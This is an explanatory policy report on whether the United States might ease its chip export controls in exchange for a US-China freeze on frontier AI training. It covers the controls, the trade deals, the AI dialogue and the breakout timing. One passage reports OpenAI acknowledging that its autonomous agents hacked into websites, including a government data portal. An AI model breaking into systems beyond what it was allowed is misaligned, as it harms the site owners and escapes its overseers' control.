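# Relief from US chip export controls as a concession in negotiations over a frontier AI freeze

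## What do the US chip controls restrict, and what would a frontier AI freeze restrict?

The United States and China could exchange relief from US chip export controls for a freeze on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Washington would ease the rules that limit Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and both countries would stop training models more capable than those that already exist. As of early December 2026, no government had publicly offered this bargain. The chip controls are law and change several times a year, while the freeze is only a proposal so far, and its advocates do not always mean the same thing by it.

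The US chip controls and a frontier AI freeze both concern compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts its billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Most of this work is multiplication and addition, which ordinary processors do far too slowly, so developers use specialised chips that do many calculations in parallel. A frontier training run uses many thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, uses little compute per request but a great deal in total.

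Large training runs need fast arithmetic and fast links between chips, while inference depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fit under US export limits, and it does far less arithmetic per second than the company's H100. Yet according to *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the controls, the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The paper also argues that inference has become central to training and to improving models already in use.

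Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one Nvidia H100. The conversion usually compares processing performance and ignores memory. Nvidia's later H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because, as IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* points out, it is essentially an H100 with more memory. The unit is a fair guide to training capacity, but it understates what an H200 adds for a company that mainly wants to serve users.

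### The controls, layer by layer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export rules, released the first package of controls on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced chips, computers that contain them, and certain goods bound for supercomputers in China. BIS cited China's military modernisation as the reason.

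Most of these controls require exporters to get a licence from BIS rather than banning sales outright, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. BIS starts from refusal under a "presumption of denial" and weighs each application under "case-by-case" review. Washington can therefore loosen a control considerably by changing the review policy, without removing anything from the list of controlled goods. BIS also claims authority over some goods that no American company made. Under the foreign direct product rule, these include chips from a factory in Taiwan if US technology or equipment went into making them.

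**Finished chips.** The test for a finished chip starts from its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. In 2022 BIS set limits that combined processing power with the speed of the links between chips, and Nvidia promptly sold China products that fell just short of them. IFP attributes the strong models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to American chips that were still legal because the restrictions came late.

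The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the test in October 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS dropped link speed and adopted performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest category now covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The density test stops designers from avoiding the 4,800 limit by selling several small, dense chips in place of a large one. A looser category covers a band of weaker chips. The published limits do not fully determine which chips can be sold. The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and cleared them again in July, as Becher (2025) recounted in *Trump Lifted the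 AI Chip Ban on China*.

What may go to China today depends on a rule of 15 January 2026, which followed President Trump's decision a month earlier to let Nvidia sell the H200 there. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second move from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The bureau names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Several conditions apply:

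- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave.
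- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places.

The permission covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a Chinese company wants the H200 for a data centre it owns in another country. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the limits. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump told Fox News in November that sales might follow in two or three years, once Blackwell is no longer the most advanced line.

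Advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms design for themselves, need high-bandwidth memory, a fast, stacked memory that sits beside the processor. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to control it as a separate item in December 2024, through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) lists two new foreign direct product rules in the same package. Such rules extend US controls to some goods made abroad, which matters because companies outside the United States, chiefly in South Korea, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

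**Chipmaking equipment.** The 2022 package also restricted the machines that make advanced chips, and BIS widened those restrictions a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). According to Mondaq, the changes added equipment for certain chips below 16 nanometres, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions. Japanese and Dutch firms make some of the most important machines, especially lithography tools. Equipment controls work slowly, because a machine that China cannot buy this year reduces the number of chips its factories can make over the following years. The Congressional Research Service's updated *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) still lists some equipment and the technology for older generations of chips as open to Chinese buyers.

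**Listed companies.** Suppliers need a licence to send American goods to companies on the Entity List. BIS added 140 names in December 2024. By September 2025 the list held about 1,100 Chinese entities out of some 3,400, according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. That month BIS extended the restrictions to any subsidiary at least half owned by a listed company, and China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments then suspended these measures under the trade truce of autumn 2025, which also suspended tariffs on both sides and now runs to 10 January 2027. The list itself still applies, and in late November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over alleged diversion of chips to China.

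### Remote access and the rule of 16 November 2026

A Chinese company can use chips without owning them by renting time in a Malaysian or Singaporean data centre over the internet. For years BIS treated that as lawful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's old advice that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

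Chinese firms used the gap heavily. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented access supplies 24% of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another 22%. Both figures are rough because neither the companies that rent out chips nor the smugglers publish their totals, but even half the rented share would be a large part of China's supply.

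BIS closed most of this gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, released on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the central provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the exporter knows they are destined for a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP in aggregate to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch calculation that this limit equals about 750 H100s. Sites that pool their resources count as one data centre, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer across them.

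The licence requirement applies to data centre operators as well as exporters. If a data centre starts serving a Chinese customer above the limit with chips it already has, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Operators that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. Exporters must collect evidence of how a data centre checks its customers, and if the operator cannot or will not supply it, BIS presumes the exporter knew of a forbidden use. The control also covers non-Chinese customers that train or provide models for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

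One exemption covers computing that serves only a "commercial recommender system", the software that ranks products or videos for users, provided the exporter files a report. That limit matters for Alibaba and ByteDance, which rent capacity in Malaysia and build advanced models alongside their shopping and video businesses. WilmerHale notes that data centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt from this control. A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts recipients with American parents if the supplier reports its shipments each month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with its own exception for approved entities.

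The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened the checks on factories that make advanced chips for outside designers. Its legal basis is less secure than that of the older layers. BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of the rule. A court, as well as a negotiator, might therefore ease this layer.

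### The forms a freeze could take

The controls restrict who may obtain compute, while a freeze would restrict what its parties may do with the compute they have. How much a freeze prohibited would depend on how the parties defined the limit.

A freeze could cap the compute of any one training run. There is a partial precedent in the AI Diffusion Rule, which used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models fell under its controls, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2025). An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a run of that size takes 10^11 chip-seconds, or nearly 1.2 million chip-days. Ten thousand H100s would need about 116 days at full speed, and longer in practice. The 750 H100s that a Chinese company may still rent without triggering the November rule would need more than four years.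 A cap on operations is simple to state, but developers who find better methods can train a stronger model within it. Even a cap set at the size of past runs would therefore slow progress without fully stopping it.

A speed limit, the form furthest from a freeze in the ordinary sense, would let progress continue at an agreed rate. The parties might allow the largest training runs to grow by a fixed proportion each year, or require a set interval between model generations. Chips would still be used for training as well as inference, and demand for them would keep rising.

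A ban on training models more capable than existing ones comes closest to what "freeze" suggests. It needs agreed tests of what a model can do, and it must specify whose existing models set the limit. If the limit is the best model anywhere, a developer that is behind may keep training until it reaches that level, and extra chips would help it get there. If each country must stop at the level of its own best model, extra chips would not let it train a more capable one within the rules.

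A full halt would stop all training of general-purpose models, including smaller ones and perhaps further training of models already in service. A milder version would let data centres keep answering requests. Under the strictest version, the parties would also shut down the large clusters, because hardware that runs models can usually train them too.

Only that strictest version would leave imported chips idle. Under a cap, a speed limit, a ban at existing capability or a mild halt, a Chinese company could use each additional H200 to serve more customers, or to run more copies of a model on research, programming or military work. Relief would therefore benefit Beijing from the first shipment, even while nobody trained new models. It would also give China more chips for a larger training run if the freeze ended or one side broke out of it.

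If IFP is right, inference also raises the abilities of deployed models. A developer can often get better answers from an unchanged model by letting it work longer on each problem, which takes more chips but no new training. The developer can also run a model to produce examples and then train on them, in which case most of the compute behind the improvement goes to inference. A freeze that restricted only large training runs would permit the first practice and might miss the second, and more imported chips would mean more of both.

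## Has Washington traded chip controls before, and is a freeze under discussion with Beijing?

American and Chinese officials have bargained over export controls since spring 2025, during their tariff and trade talks. Since September 2026 the two governments have also held a dialogue on AI risks, where either side could raise a freeze, and much the same people run both sets of talks.

### Controls as currency in the trade talks

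In April 2025, during a tariff war with China, the US government blocked Nvidia from selling its H20 chip there, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge on the unsold stock. By late May, Washington had also stopped exports to China of chip design software, aircraft parts and some chemicals. China had already responded to Trump's tariffs by halting exports of rare earths (metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and electronics) and requiring exporters to apply for licences. China supplies around 90% of the world's rare earths, and Gordon (2025) recounts in *U.S.-China chip war* that the stoppage halted industries in both the United States and Europe.

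Washington then rolled back most of its new restrictions. It eased the curbs on design software and aircraft parts as part of the trade negotiations, and officials argued that they needed such agreements to restart shipments of rare earth magnets. In July it signalled that it would license the H20 too. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that the licences resulted from the same easing of the trade war.

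On 11 August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its American competitor AMD would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from China in return for licences. Because the money came from American companies, it was not a concession by Beijing. Wang regards it as an add-on, a chance to raise revenue from a decision the White House had already made. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and asked why Washington should not expand it. Members of Congress from both parties objected. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, warned that the deal made American security principles look "negotiable for the right fee".

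US officials also had reasons to sell that were unrelated to rare earths. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and Bessent wanted to keep Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, from setting the standard in other countries. An official who thinks a sale helps the United States has little reason to hold out for a concession. The H20 deal is therefore weak evidence of what Washington would demand in return for relief that it considered harmful to the United States.

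The exchange of autumn 2025 was closer to a barter between governments. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, in October and shelved both the September rule on subsidiaries of listed companies and the rare-earth controls that China had imposed in reply. China also suspended its December 2024 ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. It had imposed the ban in retaliation for the Biden administration's wider chip curbs. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), the suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, but Beijing has since extended it to 10 January 2027, when the rest of the trade truce expires.

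The Biden chip controls that had provoked the ban, including the one on high-bandwidth memory, stayed in place. Beijing gave up the ban in return for lower tariffs and a halt to the newest American escalation.

The two governments seem to disagree about what the truce covers. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites Paul Triolo, who leads technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, as saying that Chinese officials regard any new US control as a violation of the Busan agreement and would retaliate with wider rare-earth controls. If Beijing's reading is right, Washington has already traded away the option of adding chip controls while the truce lasts. The Trump administration has not acted as though it made that promise.

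On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese firms, that other American chipmakers would get similar access, and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. He said he had discussed the matter with Xi, but neither government announced any Chinese concession in return, and Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases. This was a larger step than the H20 licences. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that opposes such sales, puts the H200 at nearly six times the power of the H20. Just before the announcement, the Justice Department had arrested two businessmen over an alleged smuggling ring for H200s and other chips, and a US attorney had described the H200 as among "the building blocks of AI superiority".

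FDD calls the decision a concession that sets a damaging precedent for later negotiations. This criticism is fair, at least for a freeze, because Washington can hardly ask Beijing to agree to one in exchange for a chip that Washington already licenses, unless it withdraws the licences first.

By the Washington summit of September 2026, US negotiators said they had no relief from chip controls to offer. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, told CNBC on 25 September that his team had excluded every control tied to national security from that week's trade talks, according to The Korea Times. BIS justifies the chip controls on national security grounds, so Greer appears to have meant all of them. The exclusion is less firm than it sounds, because the administration decides which controls count as security issues and which it can license for a fee. The two sides instead endorsed lower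 tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, which the White House described as "non-sensitive", and extended the truce by two months, according to The Business Times' *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on US$30 billion*.

Trump was less definite about the future. In August 2025 he had suggested that Nvidia might sell China a weakened version of its Blackwell processor. In November 2026 he told Fox News that Blackwell sales might follow in two or three years, CNA reported, but he did not name a concession he wanted in return.

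That same week, BIS released its rule on remote access, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen for the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November with "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition". According to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted and said the rule went against the two leaders' understandings.

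Beijing could then have retaliated by letting the suspension of the gallium ban lapse on 27 November, but on 24 November it announced the extension to January. Zhao Minghao, of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, told The Straits Times that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while holding a "re-escalation switch" in reserve. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, spoke of having "some patience" while the US government decided. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent said on 20 November he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports.

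With the exception of the H200, the controls that Washington eased in these deals were weeks or months old:

| What Washington eased | How long it had restricted the item | What China did in return | What the US government took from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software and aircraft parts, summer 2025 | Weeks | Eased the supply of rare earth magnets, the aim US officials gave | Nothing |
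| H20 sales, July and August 2025 | About three months | No separate step; the licences formed part of the same easing | 15% of revenue from China |
| Rule on subsidiaries of listed companies, autumn 2025 | Weeks | Shelved its October rare-earth controls and suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | Nothing |
| H200 sales, December 2025 | Since the chip came to market | Nothing announced | 25% of revenue from China |

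A government that imposes a control in spring and withdraws it in summer is back where it started, and the other side can do the same with its own new restriction. Because both sides give up little, such deals are weak evidence of whether Washington would trade away older controls. It has largely kept the restrictions of October 2022, and no deal so far has loosened the controls on high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking equipment.

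### What the AI talks have covered

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, cites former officials who valued the talks mainly for what they revealed about China's progress and vulnerabilities. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first meeting in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the meeting as part of that month's economic and trade consultations.

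Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel through which each could alert the other to AI incidents. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for the technology, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A Chinese spokesperson confirmed on 29 September that Beijing was willing to keep up the exchanges, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

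The channel addresses a problem that the researcher Christopher LaRoche described in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, had acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites LaRoche and the investor Stephen Wu, who asked what the two sides would count as an incident (a stolen model, an intrusion, a market crash) and who would be at each end of the line.

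Those questions were due for discussion in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account tied to Chinese state television, drew on a person close to the Chinese negotiators and gave three likely subjects:

- common standards for classifying and grading AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control;
- which incidents each side must report, how fast, what information it must share, and what happens if it does not;
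- a place for AI governance in wider exchanges, so that China takes a full part and more countries are heard.

Bessent gave a broadly similar list in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

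Neither list included a freeze or chips. Some of this work would still be useful for a freeze if the governments wanted one. Shared testing methods would help them enforce a ban on training beyond existing capability, and they would need to agree on what a "serious loss of control" means before they could stop work after one.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October, China's foreign ministry declined to say when the dialogue would meet or who would attend, and referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, gave the date as 27 November and called it officially confirmed. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri published on 24 November, mentioned only a meeting due that month. On 3 December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic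 & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear and reported that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up at APEC.

The state news agency reported the September meeting within a day, so the silence since 27 November suggests that the round was postponed, though the two governments may have met quietly. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to.

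The November summit produced one understanding on AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's foreign ministry said in its summary that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but it did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

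It also has a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both understandings limit what armed forces may let AI do but not how capable the AI may become, so both governments could honour them while training models as fast as they liked.

### What each government has said about slowing down

Before Xi's arrival in September, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". He meant something close to the opposite of a freeze. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took the post as a sign that he would stand by his opposition to guardrails. At the summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or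 stifle" AI. He called it "almost completely good", with some bad elements that governments had to watch.

Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety and would work on it together. That is the furthest he has gone towards a joint limit, and it falls well short of a halt on training. Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In Congress, the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for lawmakers to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban superintelligence. She was speaking for herself, not for her party, which won both chambers in the 3 November elections.

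Xi has sounded more open to limits. In Washington he said the two countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control", and he has urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulation. But a government can insist on human control and still build more capable systems, and no Chinese official has publicly proposed a halt.

Chinese government advisers have argued against slowing AI development. Speakers at a forum in Hong Kong responded to essays by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Both men said their companies had slowed internal work in recent months. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, replied that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI development strategy,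 wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful figures with vested interests.

Neither man sets policy, and both left some room for agreement. Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong urged mandatory incident reporting and said the two governments should put the incident channel into practice by agreeing which accidents to report. Amodei's latest essay proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. Gao and Amodei overlap only narrowly, on limits for systems that change themselves. A limit confined to those systems would probably meet less resistance in Beijing than a general halt on training, though neither government has publicly proposed it to the other.

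### Whether any official has linked the two

At the US-China talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress on safety to the removal of US chip controls, according to former Biden administration officials cited by The Korea Times. Washington did not accept, and it widened the controls that December. This account comes only from the American side, and the Chinese offer, as these officials described it, covered cooperation on safety but not a halt on training.

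Nobody is known to have repeated the demand in 2026. Greer attended the New York meeting on AI in September and said that export controls did not come up there. The closest statement since is an editorial of 12 November in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), which accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. The editorial set no condition and urged both sides to keep talking. When the commerce ministry protested the November rule, it invoked the leaders' understandings but did not mention the AI dialogue.

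Bessent has also kept military AI separate from chip controls. He said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he confirmed the limits on chips and remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The same negotiators, however, already handle both trade and AI. Bessent leads for Washington on relations with China and on the AI dialogue, and his department wrote the November rule with the National Security Council, although the Commerce Department issued it. He Lifeng is his counterpart on both trade and AI, and UDN reported that officials were preparing the November round within the trade consultation mechanism. If either president wanted to propose exchanging chip-control relief for restraint on AI, the two men could negotiate it without a new channel.

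Analysts explain the silence about chips in two ways. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, found it strange because Xi had regularly raised export controls with Biden. He thinks Beijing has grown confident that it can make its own chips. If he is right, relief would win less from China than it would have in 2024. Triolo attributes the silence to strong factions in both capitals that oppose anything resembling a concession, so that "neither side will acknowledge progress on any of these issues". In that case, the leaders could be discussing chips in private while their officials deny it in public, and Greer's statement would be weaker evidence than it seems. Public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Chan thinks a "grand bargain" or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

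### What the record shows about the price

Washington has eased chip controls in exchange for rare earths, calm in the trade war and a share of American companies' revenue. These benefits come quickly and are easy to check. Officials can see within weeks, for example, whether magnets have reached a car factory. In return, Beijing has only withdrawn restrictions that it had imposed as leverage, and it has never accepted a limit on its own technology in exchange for relief. A freeze would require much more of Beijing, and American officials would find it far harder to tell whether China was complying.

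The evidence that Washington would relax chip controls is stronger than the evidence that it wants an AI freeze in return. No US administration has asked China for restraint on AI in exchange for chips, and the current one says it does not want to halt US development either. Trump's readiness to license the H200 for a quarter of the revenue shows that he is willing to loosen the controls, and that Beijing can get some relief without offering anything. That gives Beijing a reason to wait.

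## Would a freeze that left the chip controls in place lock in the American lead?

Beijing can wait for relief from the chip controls as long as it is free to train better models in the meantime. If it signed a freeze and the controls stayed, it would give up that freedom without easing its chip shortage. Critics could call this lock-in, because the agreement would preserve an advantage one side held when it was signed.

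The argument that it would is that if each country had to stop at the level of its own best model, whoever led when the freeze was signed would stay ahead for as long as it lasted. American developers lead now, and Chinese experts concede this. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, notes in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) that the developer of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, acknowledges in its technical report that the model trails the strongest American systems.

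The chip controls would meanwhile keep the two countries' stocks of chips unequal. American companies would go on buying Nvidia's newest chips, while Chinese companies would rely on domestic chips, licensed H200s, small amounts of rented compute and smuggled chips. Both countries would use the chips they no longer needed for training for inference, but the United States could run more copies of its models, which would also be better. When the freeze ended, or if someone broke it, it could also train the next generation faster.

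A freeze would also stop Chinese developers from gaining further in ways that don't depend on more compute, while the controls would still limit how much they have. Cai takes Kimi K3 as evidence that years of chip restrictions failed to keep Chinese models from approaching the frontier. Chinese developers have evidently made up for some of their shortage of compute through better methods, learning from American models, or both.

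### What eleven times the chips would buy

During training, chips run well below full speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Suppose that each H100-equivalent delivers 4×10^14 useful operations a second, that China has 1 million of them and the United States 11 million, and that the first model above the freeze's limit needs 10^28 operations, a hundred times the threshold in the repealed AI Diffusion Rule. These are round numbers for illustration, and estimates of the real ratio between the two countries' chip stocks vary.

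China's million chips would together perform 4×10^20 operations a second, so a run of 10^28 operations would take them 25 million seconds, or 289 days. The American stock would finish the same run in 26 days.

The difference matters most for breakout, which means leaving a freeze, openly or in secret, and training a more capable model before the other side can respond. If China started a secret 289-day run, the United States could discover it as late as day 263, start its own 26-day run at once and finish at the same time. If American developers first needed 60 days to reassemble their teams and clear their chips of other work, they would have to discover it by day 203. If the United States broke out instead, China would finish 263 days later even if it started its own run on the first day. The American run would also be easier to hide because it is shorter.

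In this example, each side has a different reason to worry about cheating. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expressed the American fear in his September essay, in a passage relayed by UDN's *狠踩大陸AI發展？科技巨頭拋「AI減速論」 環球時報指是冷戰劇本*. He worries that democracies would restrain themselves while China stopped complying and built AI strong enough for geopolitical dominance. With the controls in place and eleven times as many chips as China, the United States would have months to respond to such a breakout. China would have no comparable protection against American cheating and would have to rely on American good faith or very fast detection.

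Several of the assumptions favour the American side. The 11 million chips would be spread across rival companies and many data centres, and most would be busy serving customers. If Washington left the response to one company with 2 million chips, the run would take 145 days. Beijing has more power to direct its companies and might pool all 1 million of its chips, which would reduce the American advantage to two to one. Better methods would also narrow the advantage. A Chinese team that needed only a third of the operations would finish in 96 days, and the United States would have to detect the run within 70 days.

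### How Chinese officials and commentators answered the calls to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He asked the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities and said that global pacing would need China's cooperation, but he also wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese commentators were therefore replying to a proposal for a slowdown that kept the controls.

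Global Times, a state newspaper, responded the next day with a commentary that Beijing Daily reposted as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). It said that under Amodei's plan the United States would first choke off China's supplies to widen the gap, then negotiate a joint slowdown on conditions. No other Chinese reply came closer to the lock-in argument, and its description of his plan is largely fair. UDN's account confirms that he wanted democracies to keep their lead over authoritarian states while they slowed down. But the commentary left out a limit he set, described in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that American companies could slow only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. A slowdown of that size could use up the lead. The commentary also accused Amodei of trying to shut China out of global AI governance, which is hard to reconcile with his call for cooperation.

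The Global Times commentary called the essay a "Cold War playbook", a phrase that Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrongly attributed to Xi Jinping. The newspaper's commentaries show what Chinese state media want readers to think of a proposal, but they are a weaker guide to what Beijing would accept in a negotiation.

The government's own reply was vaguer. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, told reporters on 14 September that all parties should work together on AI. He added that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). He is not reported to have mentioned chips or said whether China would slow down.

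Hu Xijin, a commentator and former editor of Global Times, was more forthcoming the same day. In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), he accepted that Amodei really wanted to reduce the risks of AI, but accused him of also building a cage for Chinese AI. Hu conceded that China has far less compute than the American laboratories. He estimated that Chinese models were level with the best American ones or three to six months behind, and argued that their low price had spread them through Chinese industry. He thinks American companies need China's wide use of AI to slow down as well as its research.

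That last claim affects the lock-in argument in a way Hu did not spell out. If China's strength lies in using AI widely, a freeze on training would leave that strength intact, and could even help it, because cheap models would no longer have to keep up with advances at the frontier. But wide use requires chips for inference, so the controls would then be the part of the package that hurt China.

In Qi (2026), a Global Times report of 16 September titled *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Chinese experts claimed that Americans who wanted to slow AI and Americans who opposed a moratorium shared the aim of containing China and preserving American dominance. A week later Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that certain major powers were trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly. At the same meeting Michael Kratsios,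 the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause development, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Since Washington was not offering a freeze, Fu was criticising American policy in general. He also asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported.

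China objected to technology barriers well before Amodei published his essay. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Beijing said every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposed technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that create barriers or disrupt the AI supply chain. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, complained about the "overstretching" of national security concerns. Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, has asked countries not to form exclusive groups in AI, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*.

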